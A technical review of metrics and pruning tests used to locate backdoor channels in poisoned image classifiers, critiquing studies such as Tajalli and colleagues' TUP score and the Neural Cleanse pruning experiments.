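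The control in that comparison covers only the BadNets patch, but the eleven attacks also included reflections and photographic filters. These alter far more of the picture, and a clean model might well react to them. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) plotted the TAC of all 512 channels for several attacks next to the values for benign models, and found that TAC was substantially higher in the backdoored models. They did not combine the backdoored and benign values into a single number.

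### Ten attacks on four datasets

Tajalli and colleagues took that step in October 2026 in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a study of how visible backdoors are. Its premise is that an attack can be hard to see in the image but conspicuous inside the network. The team measured ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs), mostly at two poisoning rates, using 76 backdoored ResNet-18 models in total.

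Besides BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack, they tested six attacks:

- Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend weaken the link between trigger and target class so that triggered images look less distinct inside the network.
- Narcissus and Grond poison only images of the target class and leave their labels correct.
- DFST uses a change of photographic style as its trigger and requires control of the training.
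- DFBA edits the weights of a finished model, without any data.

For each model they report the highest TAC in the final convolutional layer and the highest UCLC in any layer. UCLC is an upper bound, computed from the weights alone, on how strongly a channel can respond to a change in the input. They also introduce the TAC-UCLC product (TUP). For channel j,

R = (TAC of channel j in the backdoored model) / (TAC of channel j in the benign model),

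TUP = R · (UCLC of channel j),

and the reported figure is the average over the final layer. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, except for DFBA, which poisons no data:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Highest TAC | Highest UCLC | Average TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.09 | – |
| BadNets | 100% | 3.90 | 6.59 | 16.2 |
| Blend | 99.8% | 3.05 | 6.49 | 3.68 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 10.7 | 6.33 | 9.30 |
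| BppAttack | 99.8% | 8.50 | 9.42 | 21.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 6.44 | 10.7 | 8.38 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 2.14 | 5.60 | 3.34 |
| DFST | 100% | 6.41 | 6.16 | 3.70 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 6.23 | 7.37 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 2.43 | 3.60 | 1.87 |
| DFBA | 100% | 413 | 17.8 | 10.2 |

DFBA has an extreme TAC because the attack runs through a single channel per layer. For BadNets, Blend, WaNet and DFST, the highest UCLC is barely different from that of the model with no backdoor. The two adaptive attacks often failed at this poisoning rate, so their gaps are hard to interpret.

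Raw TAC values are not comparable across datasets. WaNet's highest value is 10.7 on CIFAR-10, 20.9 on CIFAR-100, 31.1 on Tiny-ImageNet and 64.0 on Imagenette. Part of the increase probably comes from image size, because larger images produce larger final maps and the L2 norm grows with the number of cells. Tajalli and colleagues found that their three internal measures ranked the models more consistently within a dataset (average rank correlation 0.50) than across all datasets pooled (0.27), which they attribute to the different activation scales.

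TAC also depends on the poisoning rate. When 0.3% of images are poisoned instead of 5%, the highest TAC on CIFAR-10 rises from 3.90 to 8.03 for BadNets and from 6.41 to 11.8 for DFST. The looser limit that batch normalization sets at low rates may contribute to these increases, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the highest TAC for Narcissus falls from 6.23 to 2.15 while the attack still succeeds 98.9% of the time.

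Taking the benign model into account changes the order of the attacks. DFST has a higher TAC than BadNets but less than a quarter of its TUP. DFST's style filter changes the pixels by 487 per image, compared with 13.2 for the BadNets patch. If the filter also greatly changes the channel activations of a benign model, that would explain DFST's lower TUP.

Dividing by the benign response may overcorrect for trigger size. Tajalli and colleagues write that the ratio cancels the part of the response due to the trigger's size. This is right if the backdoor multiplies the benign response, but if it adds a fixed amount, the ratio falls as the benign response grows. For example, if the backdoor adds 6, a small trigger with a benign response of 1 gives a ratio of 7/1 = 7, while a large trigger with a benign response of 6 gives 12/6 = 2. Subtracting the benign response would give 6 in both cases.

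This matters for the study's main finding, that attacks with small changes to the image tend to leave large traces inside the network. The strongest such correlation is between total pixel change and TUP (95% confidence interval −0.80 to −0.47). Part of this correlation could come from the formula itself, because a larger trigger usually means a larger denominator.

### Responding to the trigger and influencing the output

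Tajalli and colleagues multiply by UCLC, which they describe as an estimate of a channel's downstream influence, because a channel may respond strongly to the trigger without affecting the prediction. They want TUP to pick out channels that do both.

The reasoning is sound, but UCLC is the wrong quantity for it. Zheng and colleagues defined UCLC, in the paper that introduced TAC, as a bound on how much a channel's own output can change when the input image changes. It is the product of the size of the channel's incoming weights and a factor shared by the whole layer, and it does not include the weights that carry the channel's output to the next layer. Zheng and colleagues contrast their measure with Wu and Wang's method, which tests how sensitive the network's output is to a disturbance of the channel. TUP thus multiplies an observed response to one trigger by a bound on the response to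 any change, and a channel with no effect on the prediction can score highly on both.

Using TUP also makes the scaling problem worse. If we multiply a channel of the backdoored model by c and divide by c in the next layer to compensate, the channel's TAC and UCLC are each multiplied by c, so its TUP is multiplied by c².

Multiplying TAC by the size of a channel's outgoing weights would solve both problems in the layer before the classifier. If w is the vector of a channel's weights to the ten classes, TAC · ‖w‖ stays the same when the channel is rescaled, because w shrinks by the same factor as TAC grows. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* uses a similar product, variance times squared outgoing weights. In earlier layers this only partly works, because the next layer's channels can also be rescaled, which changes the outgoing weights.

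The Grond attack shows how much UCLC can affect the product. Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues designed it to replace the weights of channels with unusually high UCLC by the layer's average weights after every round of training. Tajalli and colleagues trained 15 models with Grond and compared them with 28 models backdoored by BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack. All 15 had lower TUP (at most 1.87, against at least 3.61) and lower UCLC than any of the 28, but the two groups overlapped in TAC. Grond's low TUP may therefore owe a good deal to its suppression of UCLC.

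### Whether channel j is the same channel in two models

The ratio R compares channel j of one model with channel j of another, but the numbering of channels is arbitrary. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that one can reorder the channels of a batch-normalized layer without changing the network, provided that the normalization parameters and stored statistics move with them. The following layer's weights must also be reordered to match. In two separately trained networks, channel 17 might respond to fur in one and to straight edges in the other, and the ratio of the two channels' gaps would mean nothing.

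Tajalli and colleagues pair the channels by number. When they retrained four of the attacks with new random seeds, they trained the benign reference models with the same seeds. This should give each pair of models the same starting weights, so some channels may develop similar roles. However, the poisoned images alter training from early on, and they did not test how many channels still correspond at the end.

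The average TUP is less vulnerable to a bad pairing of channels than the individual values are. If the pairing were random, the average would, apart from chance, equal the average of TAC · UCLC in the backdoored model times the average of 1/TAC in the benign one, and neither factor depends on which channels are paired. This may help explain why TUP put the four attacks in the same order for all five seeds, with a median variation of 6.9%, while UCLC varied by 16.6% and its rankings from different seeds were essentially unrelated. But quiet channels dominate the average of 1/TAC. For benign gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, the average is 3.25, and the quiet channel contributes 2.5 of that. Tajalli and colleagues also plot TUP channel by channel to mark the top ten in each model, and those individual values don't have the protection of averaging.

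A researcher could first match the backdoored model's channels to the benign model's, for example by pairing those whose values rise and fall together over the same clean images. A simpler method is to sort each model's gaps and compare them by rank, the largest with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. This shows whether the backdoored layer has unusually large gaps, but not which of its channels would have responded to the trigger without the backdoor. Matching is unnecessary for an attack like DFBA, because the model before the edit is a benign reference whose channels correspond exactly to the backdoored model's.

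### Unusual for the channel, the layer or a backdoored model

Suppose three channels of a backdoored model are correctly matched to channels of a benign one. For simplicity, each channel has one value per image.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Clean standard deviation | 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gap in the benign model | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap / clean standard deviation | 2 | 6 | 3 |
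| Gap / benign gap | 1.2 | 2 | 12 |

P has the largest raw gap, but its activation varies widely on clean images, and it reacts almost as strongly in a model without the backdoor. Q is usually quiet, and its gap is the largest relative to its clean standard deviation. R is the best candidate for something the network learned from the poisoned images, but it stands out only in a comparison with the benign model. Dividing by the clean standard deviation therefore shows whether a response is unusual for that channel, while a benign control shows whether it is unusual for a network without the backdoor. Since the two models can have different scales, it is safest to standardize the gaps in each before comparing them.

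Zheng and colleagues compare each channel with the others in its layer and prune those whose UCLC is more than three standard deviations above the layer's mean. Applied to gaps, this rule sets a cutoff within each layer but doesn't change the order of its channels. It works best when few channels respond. If a share p of the channels has the same large gap and the rest have none, each responding channel is √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. That is 22.6 for a single channel out of 512, but only 3 once a tenth of the channels respond, and the rule then finds no outliers.

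## How steeply the gap falls off and how many channels hold most of it

Let g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ … ≥ gₘ be the gaps of a layer's m channels, sorted from the most responsive channel to the least. Sorting unequal gaps always gives a falling curve, whether or not the network has a backdoor, so only the steepness is informative. Steepness can reasonably be defined in several ways, which give different counts of channels.

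### Counting the channels in a layer of eight

In a hypothetical layer with eight channels, each channel yields one value per image, as in the penultimate layer of ResNet-18. If the trigger raises these values by 12, 6, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on every image, the gaps add up to 26.

The top-k share is the fraction of this total that the k highest-ranked channels hold:

top-k share = (g₁ + … + gₖ) / (g₁ + … + gₘ).

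The top channel holds 46% of the total gap, the top two hold 69%, the top three 81%, the top four 88% and the top five 92%. It therefore takes three channels to hold at least 80% of the total and five to hold at least 90%. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, so a channel count means little unless the threshold is given with it.

Squaring the gaps first lowers the number of channels needed to reach 80% to two. The squares add up to 195.5, of which channel 1 holds 74% and the first two channels together hold 92%. Squaring makes sense when the gap is an L2 norm because, for any one image, the squared norms of the channels' difference maps add up to the squared norm of the whole layer's change, which is not generally true of the unsquared norms. (This holds only approximately for TAC, which averages the norms over images before they are squared.) But squaring gives extra weight to large gaps, so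 the top-k share of the squares is never smaller than the top-k share of the gaps.

The participation ratio needs no threshold:

participation ratio = (g₁ + … + gₘ)² / (g₁² + … + gₘ²).

Here the ratio is 26² / 195.5, or about 3.5. If j channels have equal gaps and the others have none, the ratio is exactly j. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, so that tiny parties add almost nothing to the count. A ratio of 3.5 means the layer's response is about as concentrated as if three or four channels shared it equally, but it does not identify which channels those are.

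### Checking the participation ratio against six requirements

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of concentration against six requirements, most of which come from the study of wealth inequality. One of the fifteen divides the square root of the sum of squares by the sum. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the square of that measure, so it falls as the measure rises.

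The participation ratio meets the most basic requirements for a measure of concentration. By this measure, a layer becomes less concentrated when some of the gap shifts from a channel with a larger gap to one with a smaller gap, as long as the two don't change places. Multiplying every gap in the layer by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can compare models whose gaps differ greatly in overall size, as WaNet's do between CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

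The participation ratio fails two other requirements from Hurley and Rickard, but these failures are harmless for counting channels. They require that adding zeros increases concentration and that duplicating every value leaves it unchanged. Adding zeros doesn't change the participation ratio, and duplicating every value doubles it, which is how a count of responding channels should behave.

To compare layers of different widths, such as 64 and 512 channels, one can divide the ratio by m or use the Gini index, the only one of the fifteen measures that met all six requirements. The index is 0 when all gaps are equal and close to 1 when only one channel in a wide layer has a nonzero gap. For the eight channels above, it is 0.55.

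Duplicating channels also raises any count without changing the network's predictions. If a researcher replaces each channel with two identical copies and halves each copy's outgoing weights, the participation ratio doubles and the number of channels that hold 80% of the gap roughly doubles.

Hurley and Rickard also list the measure as failing the requirement that adding the same amount to every value should reduce concentration. This is an error in their algebra. The participation ratio can also be written as

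m / (1 + (s/ḡ)²),

where ḡ is the mean gap and s is the standard deviation of the gaps across channels. Adding a constant raises ḡ and leaves s alone, so the ratio has to rise unless all the gaps were equal to begin with. In their own test case, where the values 1, 3 and 5 become 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5, it goes from 2.31 to 2.46.

Channels unrelated to the backdoor also have small activation gaps, which keep the curve from falling to zero and make the backdoor response look more widely spread than it is.

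### Cliffs, slopes and flat curves

The floor has little effect in a layer of eight channels but a very large effect in a layer of 512. The table gives four invented curves for a 512-channel layer.

| Shape of the curve | Top-5 share | Channels holding 80% of the gap | Channels holding 80% of the squared gap | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, silent tail: five gaps of 100, the rest 0 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
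| Cliff, noisy tail: five gaps of 100, the rest 1 | 50% | 311 | 5 | 20 |
| Smooth decline: 100 divided by the rank | 33% | 131 | 3 | 28 |
| Flat: every gap 1 | 1% | 410 | 410 | 512 |

The two cliffs would look almost identical on a plot, but in the second, the 507 channels with a gap of 1 together contribute slightly more to the summed gap than the five channels with a gap of 100. Reaching 80% of the sum then takes 311 channels, more than twice as many as in the smooth decline. Squaring the gaps largely removes the effect of the noisy tail, but it makes the smooth decline look more concentrated than either cliff, because no other channel in that curve has a gap as large as the top one.

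None of these numbers alone distinguishes a cliff, meaning a single drop far larger than the others, from a gradual decline. The ratio of each gap to the next, gₖ / gₖ₊₁, is a better test. In the second curve, this ratio is 100 between the fifth and sixth channels and 1 everywhere else. In the smoothly declining curve, it starts at 2 and shrinks steadily towards 1. By this test, the layer of eight channels has no cliff, because its largest ratio is only 2 and occurs four times.

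A benign reference model gives an estimate of the floor. Subtracting 1 from every gap in the second curve leaves five gaps of 99 and reduces the rest to zero, so the participation ratio falls from 20 to 5.

DFBA, which edits one channel per layer, probably has the sharpest drop from the top channel to the rest. Its highest TAC on CIFAR-10 is 413, but the share of the total held by that channel also depends on the other 511. If those all had a TAC of 1, the edited channel would hold 45% of the total and the participation ratio would be 5, but the mean over the layer would be only 1.8. Tajalli and colleagues warn that their own TUP score, which averages over channels, can be diluted in this way. On CIFAR-10, DFBA has a lower average TUP than BadNets or BppAttack, although its highest TAC is more than 48 times that of either.

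Averaging over images can also hide a steep drop in the gap from one channel to the next. Suppose four channels each change by 8 on a different quarter of the images and not at all on the rest. Each has an average gap of 2, and the participation ratio is 4, although only one channel responds to the trigger in any given image. Computing the ratio for each image and then averaging gives 1. The difference could matter for attacks such as Input-aware, which generates a new trigger for every image.

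### From the size of the change to its effect on the prediction

All of these counts depend on each channel's arbitrary scale. Dividing each gap by the channel's clean standard deviation removes that dependence. Suppose the eight channels have clean standard deviations of 6, 1, 1, 2, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their standardized gaps are then 2, 6, 3, 1, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Channel 2 moves into first place, and channel 1 drops to a tie for fourth. The curve also becomes flatter, and reaching 80% of the total takes five channels instead of three.

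A standardized gap still measures only how unusual a change is. In the penultimate layer it is possible to measure what the change does to the prediction. Iwahana and colleagues start from the condition that the network assigns an image to class t only if the score of t is at least as high as that of every other class. What matters is therefore the lead of t over each rival r. If Sⱼ is the signed mean change in channel j, and tⱼ and rⱼ are the classifier's weights from that channel to the two classes, then the trigger raises the average lead of t over r by exactly

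(t₁ − r₁)S₁ + (t₂ − r₂)S₂ + … + (tₘ − rₘ)Sₘ.

The classifier's biases cancel because they are the same with and without the trigger. Each term is one channel's output-weighted gap. The formula uses differences between weights because a channel that raises both classes' scores equally cannot change which scores higher. Like the standardized gap, each term does not change if we rescale the channel and adjust the classifier's weights to compensate.

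For the layer of eight, let the weight differences be 0.1, 1.5, 1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0:

| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standardized gap | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Output-weighted gap | 1.2 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target class gains 13.7 on its rival. Channel 2 supplies 66% of this gain, and channels 2 and 3 together supply 88%. Channel 1, which has by far the largest raw gap, supplies less than 9%. Four channels that respond to the trigger contribute nothing.

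| Definition of the response | Channels holding 80% | Participation ratio | Share of channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3 | 3.5 | 46% |
| Squared gap | 2 | 1.7 | 74% |
| Standardized gap | 5 | 5.6 | 10% |
| Output-weighted gap | 2 | 2.0 | 9% |

Channels 1 and 2 hold most of the squared gap, while channels 2 and 3 hold most of the output-weighted gap. Both measures give a count of two, so matching counts are not evidence that the channels are the same.

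Output-weighted gaps can be negative, in which case shares of the total no longer make sense. If the weight difference of channel 4 were −2 instead of 0, its term would be −4, the total gain would fall to 9.7, and channels 2 and 3 would supply 124% of it.

The rival's lead on clean images is a more natural threshold than 80%. Suppose the rival leads the target class by 10 points on an average clean image. Channel 2 alone shifts the difference by 9 points, which is not enough, but channels 2 and 3 together shift it by 12, so the target class wins. The number of channels needed is still meaningful when some terms are negative, as long as one also checks whether those terms cancel the win. This number is for the average image, so an image with a larger rival lead may need another channel.

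The ranking also depends on which rival class the target is compared with. In CIFAR-10, any target class has nine possible rivals, and the most important is usually the image's true class. If channel 1 had a weight difference of 1 against some other class, its term would be 12 and it would rank first again. One can use each image's true class as the rival and average the terms over images, or report a separate ranking for each class. A channel that ranks first against every rival is a much stronger candidate than one that ranks first only against cats.

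The formula is exact only in the penultimate layer, because everything after it is linear. The published curves that follow show unweighted TAC.

### The sorted curves in the sharpness-aware training study

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) wanted to find the poisoned images in a training set. The usual methods train a model on the suspect data and look for images that it represents differently from the rest. They often fail when there are few poisoned images or the trigger is faint, and the team suspected that this was because the backdoor channels responded weakly.

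One study defines the strength of a backdoor as the mean of the K highest TAC values, and uses K = 2 in its main comparison. The comparison covers ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the images poisoned, under various attacks and detection methods. The full study uses ten attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Adap-Blend. The researchers scored detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. The correlation between backdoor strength and AUC was 0.71, so the mean of the two highest TAC values accounts for about half of the variation in AUC.

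The mean gap of the top two channels measures how high the curve starts, not how steeply it falls. It is 9 for the layer of eight, and it would also be 9 if all eight channels had a gap of 9. The correlation suggests that a strong response helps detection, but it doesn't show whether a concentrated one does. It also doesn't show that the response is the cause, because a detector that looks for clusters or outliers may also do worse simply because it has fewer poisoned images to find.

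Studies disagree about how TAC changes with the poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues report that TAC declines noticeably as the poisoning rate and trigger strength fall, using BadNets and Blend as examples. Tajalli and colleagues found the opposite for the same two attacks. When they lowered the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.3%, the highest TAC roughly doubled for BadNets and rose from 3.05 to 4.30 for Blend. The experiments differ, partly because the weak version of Blend in the 2024 study also has a fainter overlay. Still, a low TAC curve is evidently not a reliable sign of a low poisoning rate.

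Zhang and colleagues then tried to strengthen the backdoor on purpose, to make the poisoned images easier to find. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the most harmful small change to them:

minimize over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ.

Here θ is the weights, L the training loss, ε the change, and ρ the upper limit on the size of ε. The team set ρ to 0.1.

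They plotted sorted TAC curves for models with ordinary training and with SAM. Because they sorted each model's channels separately, the plots compare channels of the same rank and don't require matching channels between networks. SAM substantially raised the high values and sometimes lowered the low ones.

A curve that rises at the top and falls in the tail becomes more concentrated. If SAM doubled the two largest gaps in the layer of eight and halved the four smallest, two channels instead of three would hold 80% of the total, and the participation ratio would drop from 3.5 to 2.5. The study plots the curves for real models but reports no such figures, including a top-k share or a count of backdoor channels.

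The team also offers a partial explanation, which they prove for a two-layer, two-class network. If a poisoned image activates a neuron whose output weight pushes strongly enough towards the target class, one training step with SAM raises the neuron's pre-activation on that image by more than an ordinary step would. Neurons that already serve the backdoor thus gain the most, which fits the rise at the top of the curve. The result does not explain why values in the tail would fall.

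Some of the steepening may come from larger weights. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, SAM increased both the TAC and the weight norms of the high-TAC channels, and larger weights can also amplify a channel's response to clean images. Clean images of the same class did become more spread out, and Zhang and colleagues had to rescale the features before running the detectors.

The detection results suggest that scale is not the whole explanation. Spectral Signatures, a method that looks for outliers among a model's features, found these shares of Blend's poisoned images:

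| Training | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 60.4% |
| SAM | 90.6% | 94.6% |

False alarms stayed below 5% in all four cases. A 34-point difference remained after rescaling, which should have removed most of SAM's advantage if SAM had only enlarged some channels.

For the comparison with weight norms, the study plots the top 20% of channels by TAC, or about 102 of the layer's 512. The 20% cutoff is a display choice, not an estimate of how many channels carry the backdoor.

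### Common attacks against benign models

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, by Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues, also plots the 512 TAC values in sorted order when comparing backdoored with benign models. Under the common attacks, some channels have TAC values well above the rest, and the paper calls these prominent neurons. Zheng and colleagues similarly saw a few outlying channels in some layers of their BadNets model.

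Neither paper gives the number of such channels or their share of the total. Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues also set no cutoff above which a channel counts as prominent, so any count taken from the plot would depend on the reader's judgment. The plots do support the weaker conclusion that the response is uneven.

A benign model could provide the missing cutoff. After standardizing the gaps in both models, one could count the channels whose gap exceeds the largest gap that the same trigger causes in the benign model. The only new step would be recording standard deviations on clean inputs. The participation ratio would need only the 512 values already used to plot each curve.

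Channels with higher TAC may often contribute more to the backdoor, as Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues infer from their plots, but TAC alone cannot establish this. In the eight-channel layer, channel 1 has twice the gap of any other channel but supplies less than a tenth of the effect.

Their own attack, Grond, spreads the response over many channels, and they find no prominent neurons in its sorted curve. Their evidence is again a plot. The low maximum that Tajalli and colleagues measured for Grond on CIFAR-10 does not settle whether the response is spread out, because Adap-Blend has an even lower maximum at the same poisoning rate. A low curve can also be steep, since halving every gap in a layer halves the maximum but leaves the top-k share and the participation ratio unchanged.

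## Whether the top-ranked channels carry the attack

A steep curve shows that a few channels change far more than the rest, but not that the attack depends on them. To test that, researchers switch channels off in ranked order and check whether the trigger still works.

### Two tests in ranking order

In a keep-only test, the researcher sets all of a layer's channels to zero except the k ranked highest, and records the smallest k at which the attack still works. In pruning from the top, the researcher sets only the top k channels to zero and records the smallest k at which the attack fails.

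When several units have the same effect, the number needed to produce the attack can differ widely from the number that must be pruned to stop it. Suppose six units in the penultimate layer are zero on clean images, and the trigger activates all of them. Each then adds 6 points to the target class's score relative to the true class. The remaining units favour the true class by 10 points, with or without the trigger. Any two of the six are enough for the attack, because together they add 12 points. Pruning four still leaves two, so five must be pruned to stop the attack.

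More generally, suppose j units contribute c points each and the true class leads by L points without them. Let q be L/c rounded down. Then q + 1 units are enough for the attack, and a defender has to remove j − q of them to stop it. The two counts add up to j + 1, so for a given j, a defender has to remove more units when the attack needs fewer. If a single unit carries the attack, as in each layer of a DFBA model, both counts are 1.

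The number of units that must be pruned also depends on how low the attack success rate has to be. If the true class leads by only 4 points on 5% of images, a single remaining trigger unit is enough for the attack to succeed on those images. Pruning five units then leaves an attack success rate of 5%, and pruning the sixth reduces it to zero.

A keep-only test also silences the units that favour the true class. In the example, nothing then counteracts the trigger, so one unit is enough for the attack to succeed instead of two (ignoring the classifier's bias terms). The masked network might even predict the target class for clean images, so its attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the share of clean images that the same network assigns to that class.

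Setting a unit to zero does not always undo the trigger's effect on it. Suppose a unit supports the true class, and the trigger lowers its activation from 8 to 0. The unit ranks high because of this large gap, but pruning it changes nothing on triggered images and weakens support for the true class on clean ones. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the attack does not use this unit. Resetting the unit to its value on the clean copy of the same image avoids this error, and that value is already available from the paired experiment.

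Pruning units one at a time cannot replace either test. In the example, removing any one of the six leaves the target class 20 points ahead, so no prediction changes and none of the six appears to matter. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) instead measures how much removing one filter from a backdoored ResNet-18 changes the loss on triggered images and the loss on clean images. This measure is more sensitive because the loss can change as the lead shrinks, before any prediction flips. However, the paper warns that these scores cannot guide pruning directly, because the effect of removing several filters is nonlinear. It also describes filters whose removal raises both losses, which means they contribute to both the attack and ordinary recognition.

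### The Neural Cleanse experiment

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) ran both tests on the same ranking, using six backdoored networks. Four had been trained on poisoned data to respond to a white square in the bottom right corner: a digit recogniser (MNIST), a traffic-sign classifier (GTSRB) and two face recognisers (YouTube Face, with 1,283 people, and PubFig, with 65). The other two were face recognisers from the developers of the Trojan attack, whose trigger is designed to excite particular neurons.

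In the penultimate layer of each network, Wang and colleagues ranked the units by the difference in their activations between clean and triggered images. When they kept only the top 1% and set the rest to zero, the attack still worked. They then averaged the activations of those top units over 1,000 randomly chosen images:

| Network | Top 1%, in units | Clean images | Reverse-engineered trigger | Attacker's trigger | Attacker's trigger / clean |
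|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 4.0 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 7.1 |
| YouTube Face | 1 or 2 | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 8.5 |
| PubFig | 41 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 4.8 |
| Trojan Square | 41 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 8.0 |
| Trojan Watermark | 41 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 11.6 |

The top units are 4 to 12 times as active on images with the attacker's trigger as on clean images. Wang and colleagues give a range of 3 to 7, which fits the reverse-engineered trigger. Part of the contrast arises because the units were chosen for their large differences, and the top five of 512 would stand out somewhat in any network. The table has no benign model for comparison. The keep-only result is stronger evidence because it concerns the prediction itself. But Wang and colleagues don't report the masked networks' attack success rate or the share of clean images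 those networks assigned to the target class.

The 512 units in the traffic-sign network form a fully connected layer, so they are not convolutional channels. Each unit computes one number from a weighted sum over all the channels and positions of the previous layer, whereas each penultimate value in ResNet-18 comes from one channel. A count of five units in the traffic-sign network therefore doesn't directly measure how many filters detect the white square.

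For the second test, Wang and colleagues pruned the same layer starting with the highest-ranked units. They ranked the units with the reverse-engineered trigger, which on GTSRB picked out nearly the same top units as the attacker's trigger. On GTSRB, they had to prune about 30% of the units (154 of 512) to bring the attack success rate close to zero, roughly thirty times as many as the keep-only test required. Clean accuracy fell by 5.06 points, from 96.51% to about 91.5%, so the network made more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary signs.

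On MNIST and PubFig, pruning between 10% and 30% of the units reduced the attack success rate to zero. On YouTube Face, clean accuracy had dropped from 97.55% to 81.4% by the time the attack success rate fell to 1.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the layer, whose 160 units serve both ordinary recognition and the backdoor. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead required removing at most 8% of its channels in these four networks.

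The loss of accuracy matters to the defender and also affects how to interpret the result. Dunnett and colleagues trace pruning defences to an early hypothesis that each component of a backdoored network serves either the main task or the backdoor. If that were true of the traffic-sign network, and the ranking put the backdoor's components first, pruning them would barely reduce accuracy on the main task.

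### What would test the redundancy explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between 1% and 30% to redundancy, meaning that lower-ranked units can still trigger the backdoor after the top ones are removed. They cite network compression research that found similar redundancy in ordinary models.

This is plausible, and the six-unit example behaves this way, but the two counts could have other causes. The keep-only test removed the evidence for the true class, so it may have made five units look more powerful than they are in the intact network. The ranking ignores the weights from each unit to the classes, so pruning may have zeroed many of the 154 units only because they ranked above a few that mattered. The thresholds also differ, since an attack that "still works" may succeed on far fewer than all images, while pruning continued until the attack failed on almost all of them.

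Three experiments could separate these explanations:

- Keep only the units ranked 6 to 10, then only those ranked 11 to 15, and so on. If many such groups produce the target class on triggered images but not on clean ones, the redundancy is real.
- Leave the top five units at their triggered values and reset the other 507 to their values on the clean copy of the image. The evidence for the true class then stays in place. If the attack now fails, the five units were enough only because the original test had removed the opposition.
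- Rank the units by output-weighted gap and prune again. If the count falls from 154 to, say, 20, the original ranking was largely to blame.

None of these experiments requires training. Because only the linear classifier follows this layer, a researcher can calculate each experiment's outcome for every image from the 512 activations and the classifier's weights, without rerunning the convolutional layers. Redundancy at this point in the network means that more units raise the target class's score than are needed to make it the highest.

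The shape of a pruning curve is ambiguous evidence of redundancy. When Liu and colleagues pruned the units that were least active on clean images first, the attack success rate in all three of their networks stayed high for a while and then fell sharply. Redundant units would produce this pattern, because the prediction changes only when the target class no longer has the highest score. But the first units pruned in their ordering may be inactive on both clean and triggered images, and removing those would also leave the attack intact. A ranking by activation gap puts such units last, so a long plateau at the start of its pruning curve would be better evidence of redundancy.

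### When the highest-ranked units are ordinary ones

Tan and Shokri give the clearest case in which the ranking picks out the wrong units. They trained backdoored networks so that clean and triggered activations look alike, then pruned units by the score Neural Cleanse uses. They computed the score with the actual trigger, so an inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger cannot explain the results.

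In a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers) trained on GTSRB with an ordinary backdoor, pruning removed the attack but lowered accuracy by about 8 points. In the version trained to hide the difference between triggered and clean activations, the ordinary units ranked first, and pruning them made clean accuracy fall steeply while the attack success rate rose. Tan and Shokri explain that the backdoor's signal becomes relatively stronger as ordinary units are removed. A keep-only test is affected in the same way, because it also removes units that oppose the backdoor's signal. In a VGG network, an older design, trained on CIFAR-10 to hide the difference in a more general way, the attack disappeared completely only when accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing.

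In these networks, the ranking correctly identified the units whose activations changed most, but those units did not carry the attack. A high top-k share in such a network would accurately describe units that are irrelevant to the backdoor.

The ranking can also fail when nobody has tried to defeat it. Tan and Shokri found that pruning did not work on two of their ordinary backdoored networks, a VGG trained on GTSRB and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both, accuracy fell below 40% before pruning removed the attack. Counting the Neural Cleanse result, three networks learned a 4-by-4 white square on GTSRB with no attempt to hide it. Removing the attack lowered accuracy by about 5 points in one and about 8 in another, and the third lost more than half of its correct predictions. The poisoning rates differed (10% for Wang and colleagues and 5% for Tan and Shokri), but that does not explain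 all of the variation, because the two networks at 5% also differed greatly. How many units carry a trigger, and how much they overlap with those used for ordinary recognition, evidently depends on the architecture as well as the attack.

### Pruning by true TAC

Few experiments prune channels by TAC computed with the attacker's trigger. In the most relevant recent one, Xu, Liu, Koffas and colleagues zeroed the weights of channels whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold for ten common attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. For every attack, they found a threshold that left clean accuracy high and the attack success rate low. They did not report the attack success rate for each number of channels removed.

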